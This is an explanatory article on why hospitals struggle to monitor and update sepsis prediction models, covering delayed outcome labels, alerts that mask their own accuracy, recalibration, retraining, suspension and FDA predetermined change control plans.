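A hospital can count its alerts the same day, but it can't be sure an alert was false until the patient has gone home without developing sepsis. A common definition, Sepsis-3, requires both signs of infection and failing organs, and researchers infer the infection from a culture and repeated doses of antibiotics. Records keep changing after discharge, and Ötles and colleagues report that most corrections arrive within 30 days.

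Small hospitals also have to wait for enough cases to detect a drop in a model's sensitivity. Suppose it has fallen from 60% to 45%. With 42 cases of sepsis, the margin of error on the new figure is about 15 percentage points, as large as the fall itself. A hospital with three cases a week needs 14 weeks to collect that many.

The official start of sepsis can also come too late to be a useful target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could accurately predict when a patient will meet that definition and still alert staff after they should have acted.

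Successful treatment can also make a model look less accurate than it is, because each case that staff prevent after an alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients trigger an alert, and 30 of those 100 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Another 20 patients develop sepsis without an alert. The model's true sensitivity is 60% (30 of 50 cases), and 30% of its alerts are correct. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 30 cases, the records will show only 10 correct alerts out of 100 and a sensitivity of 33% (10 of 30 cases).

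Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. In its simplest form,

true share of correct alerts = recorded share + (cases prevented because of the alerts / alerts).

Nobody can observe the prevented cases directly, so the method estimates them from the effect of treatment and the increase in its use. Suppose staff gave early treatment to 100 patients before the alerts existed and now give it to 150. If treatment prevents sepsis in 40% of those who receive it, the alerts prevented 50 × 0.4 = 20 cases. Adding these to the 10% in the example gives 10% + 20/100 = 30%.

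The correction recovered the true figures in simulations. To use it, a hospital would need an unbiased estimate of the effect of treatment, which is hard to get because doctors treat the sickest patients first. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit sepsis scores that update every 15 minutes. A hospital could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts.

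An alert can also raise its own measured accuracy, because it may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, both of which count towards the Sepsis-3 definition. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing recorded sepsis rates before and after each system adopted the new model. They found no significant change, which is some reassurance, although prevented cases could have offset extra diagnoses.

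### Monitor, recalibrate, retrain or suspend

Hospitals usually begin by monitoring, and alert counts are the quickest signal. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert was 9% in the week of the first COVID-19 case and 11%, 15% and 21% in the following three weeks. Someone watching that figure could have noticed the change before Michigan suspended its model. But monitoring only inputs and alerts can miss important changes. A new treatment might halve the risk of sepsis without changing a patient's vital signs on arrival, so the hospital also needs to track outcomes, even if they come late. Finlayson and colleagues also want clinicians to have an easy way to report problems, as the nurses at Michigan did.

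If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, the hospital can recalibrate it. Suppose a certain score meant a 10% chance of sepsis when 3% of patients had it, and now 6% do. The hospital can adjust the odds, which are the probability of sepsis divided by the probability of no sepsis:

new odds = old odds × (0.06/0.94) / (0.03/0.97).

The score now means a 19% chance of sepsis. This calculation assumes that patients with and without sepsis look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed. An epidemic that fills the wards with feverish patients breaks this assumption. Raising the threshold would then reduce false alerts but also lose some correct ones.

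Retraining replaces the ranking itself. It depends on recent patients resembling the next ones, and on the hospital having enough recent cases with reliable outcomes. Both conditions are reasonable to expect when change is slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives the example of 100 intensive-care patients, 11 of them with sepsis. A model trained on data from 2008–2010 would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms in 2017–2019 than it did in the training years. A hospital has years to correct a decline like that. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits to train its version of the Epic model, whereas in April 2020 Michigan had only a few weeks of pandemic data.

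Retraining on records that the alerts have already altered can also undo the alerts' benefit. In the example with 20 prevented cases, the records would show no sepsis in those patients, so the new model would treat them as low-risk. If it then stopped raising alerts for similar patients, staff might stop treating them early and the sepsis would return. With repeated retraining, the model's predictions can settle, as the bank's default estimates did, or they can swing back and forth.

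The remaining choice is to suspend the alerts, which assumes that staff will do at least as well without them. At Michigan this was a fairly safe assumption, given how few untreated patients the original model had found. Suspending a better model would do more harm. The hospital also has to decide when conditions are normal enough to restart the alerts. Michigan did restart them with the original model, which it used until it adopted the new version in November 2024.

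A model can also withhold predictions for individual patients. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which labels a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data differ too much from the training data. Alerts continue for everyone else, but the method can detect an unfamiliar case only if the unfamiliar feature appears in the data. A COVID-19 patient whose recorded fever, pulse and breathing matched those of earlier patients with sepsis could still trigger an ordinary alert.

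### Updates approved in advance

Companies that sell AI models as medical devices face an extra obstacle to updating them. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally requires a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so a model that needs frequent retraining would have to go through repeated reviews.

A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this. The maker states in advance which updates it may make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release those updates without a new application, provided they pass the planned tests. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, which are optional, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. *A decade of review in global regulation and research*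 reports that the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have agreed on five guiding principles for the plans. *SMART*, an August 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, quotes the FDA guidance on keeping a record of each change under a plan.

Suppose the maker of a sepsis model plans to retrain it every six months on the same inputs, and to release the new version only if its AUROC on the latest patients is at least 0.80. The plan covers gradual changes in patients and treatment. It might even cover retraining after a pandemic begins, because it limits which updates are allowed, not what prompts them. But if the model needs a new input, such as a test result for a new virus, the update falls outside the plan and the maker needs a new review. Even a permitted update has to wait until the outcomes of enough new patients are known.

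The maker or the hospital must also notice that an update is needed. *SMART* gives the example of a model that identifies high-risk patients, which would be checked every three months and validated again if the condition became more than 10% more or less common or if the AUROC dropped below 0.72. In the spring of 2020, the share of patients with sepsis alerts doubled in about three weeks, so a quarterly check could easily have come too late. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models for health care came with a plan for monitoring them after release.
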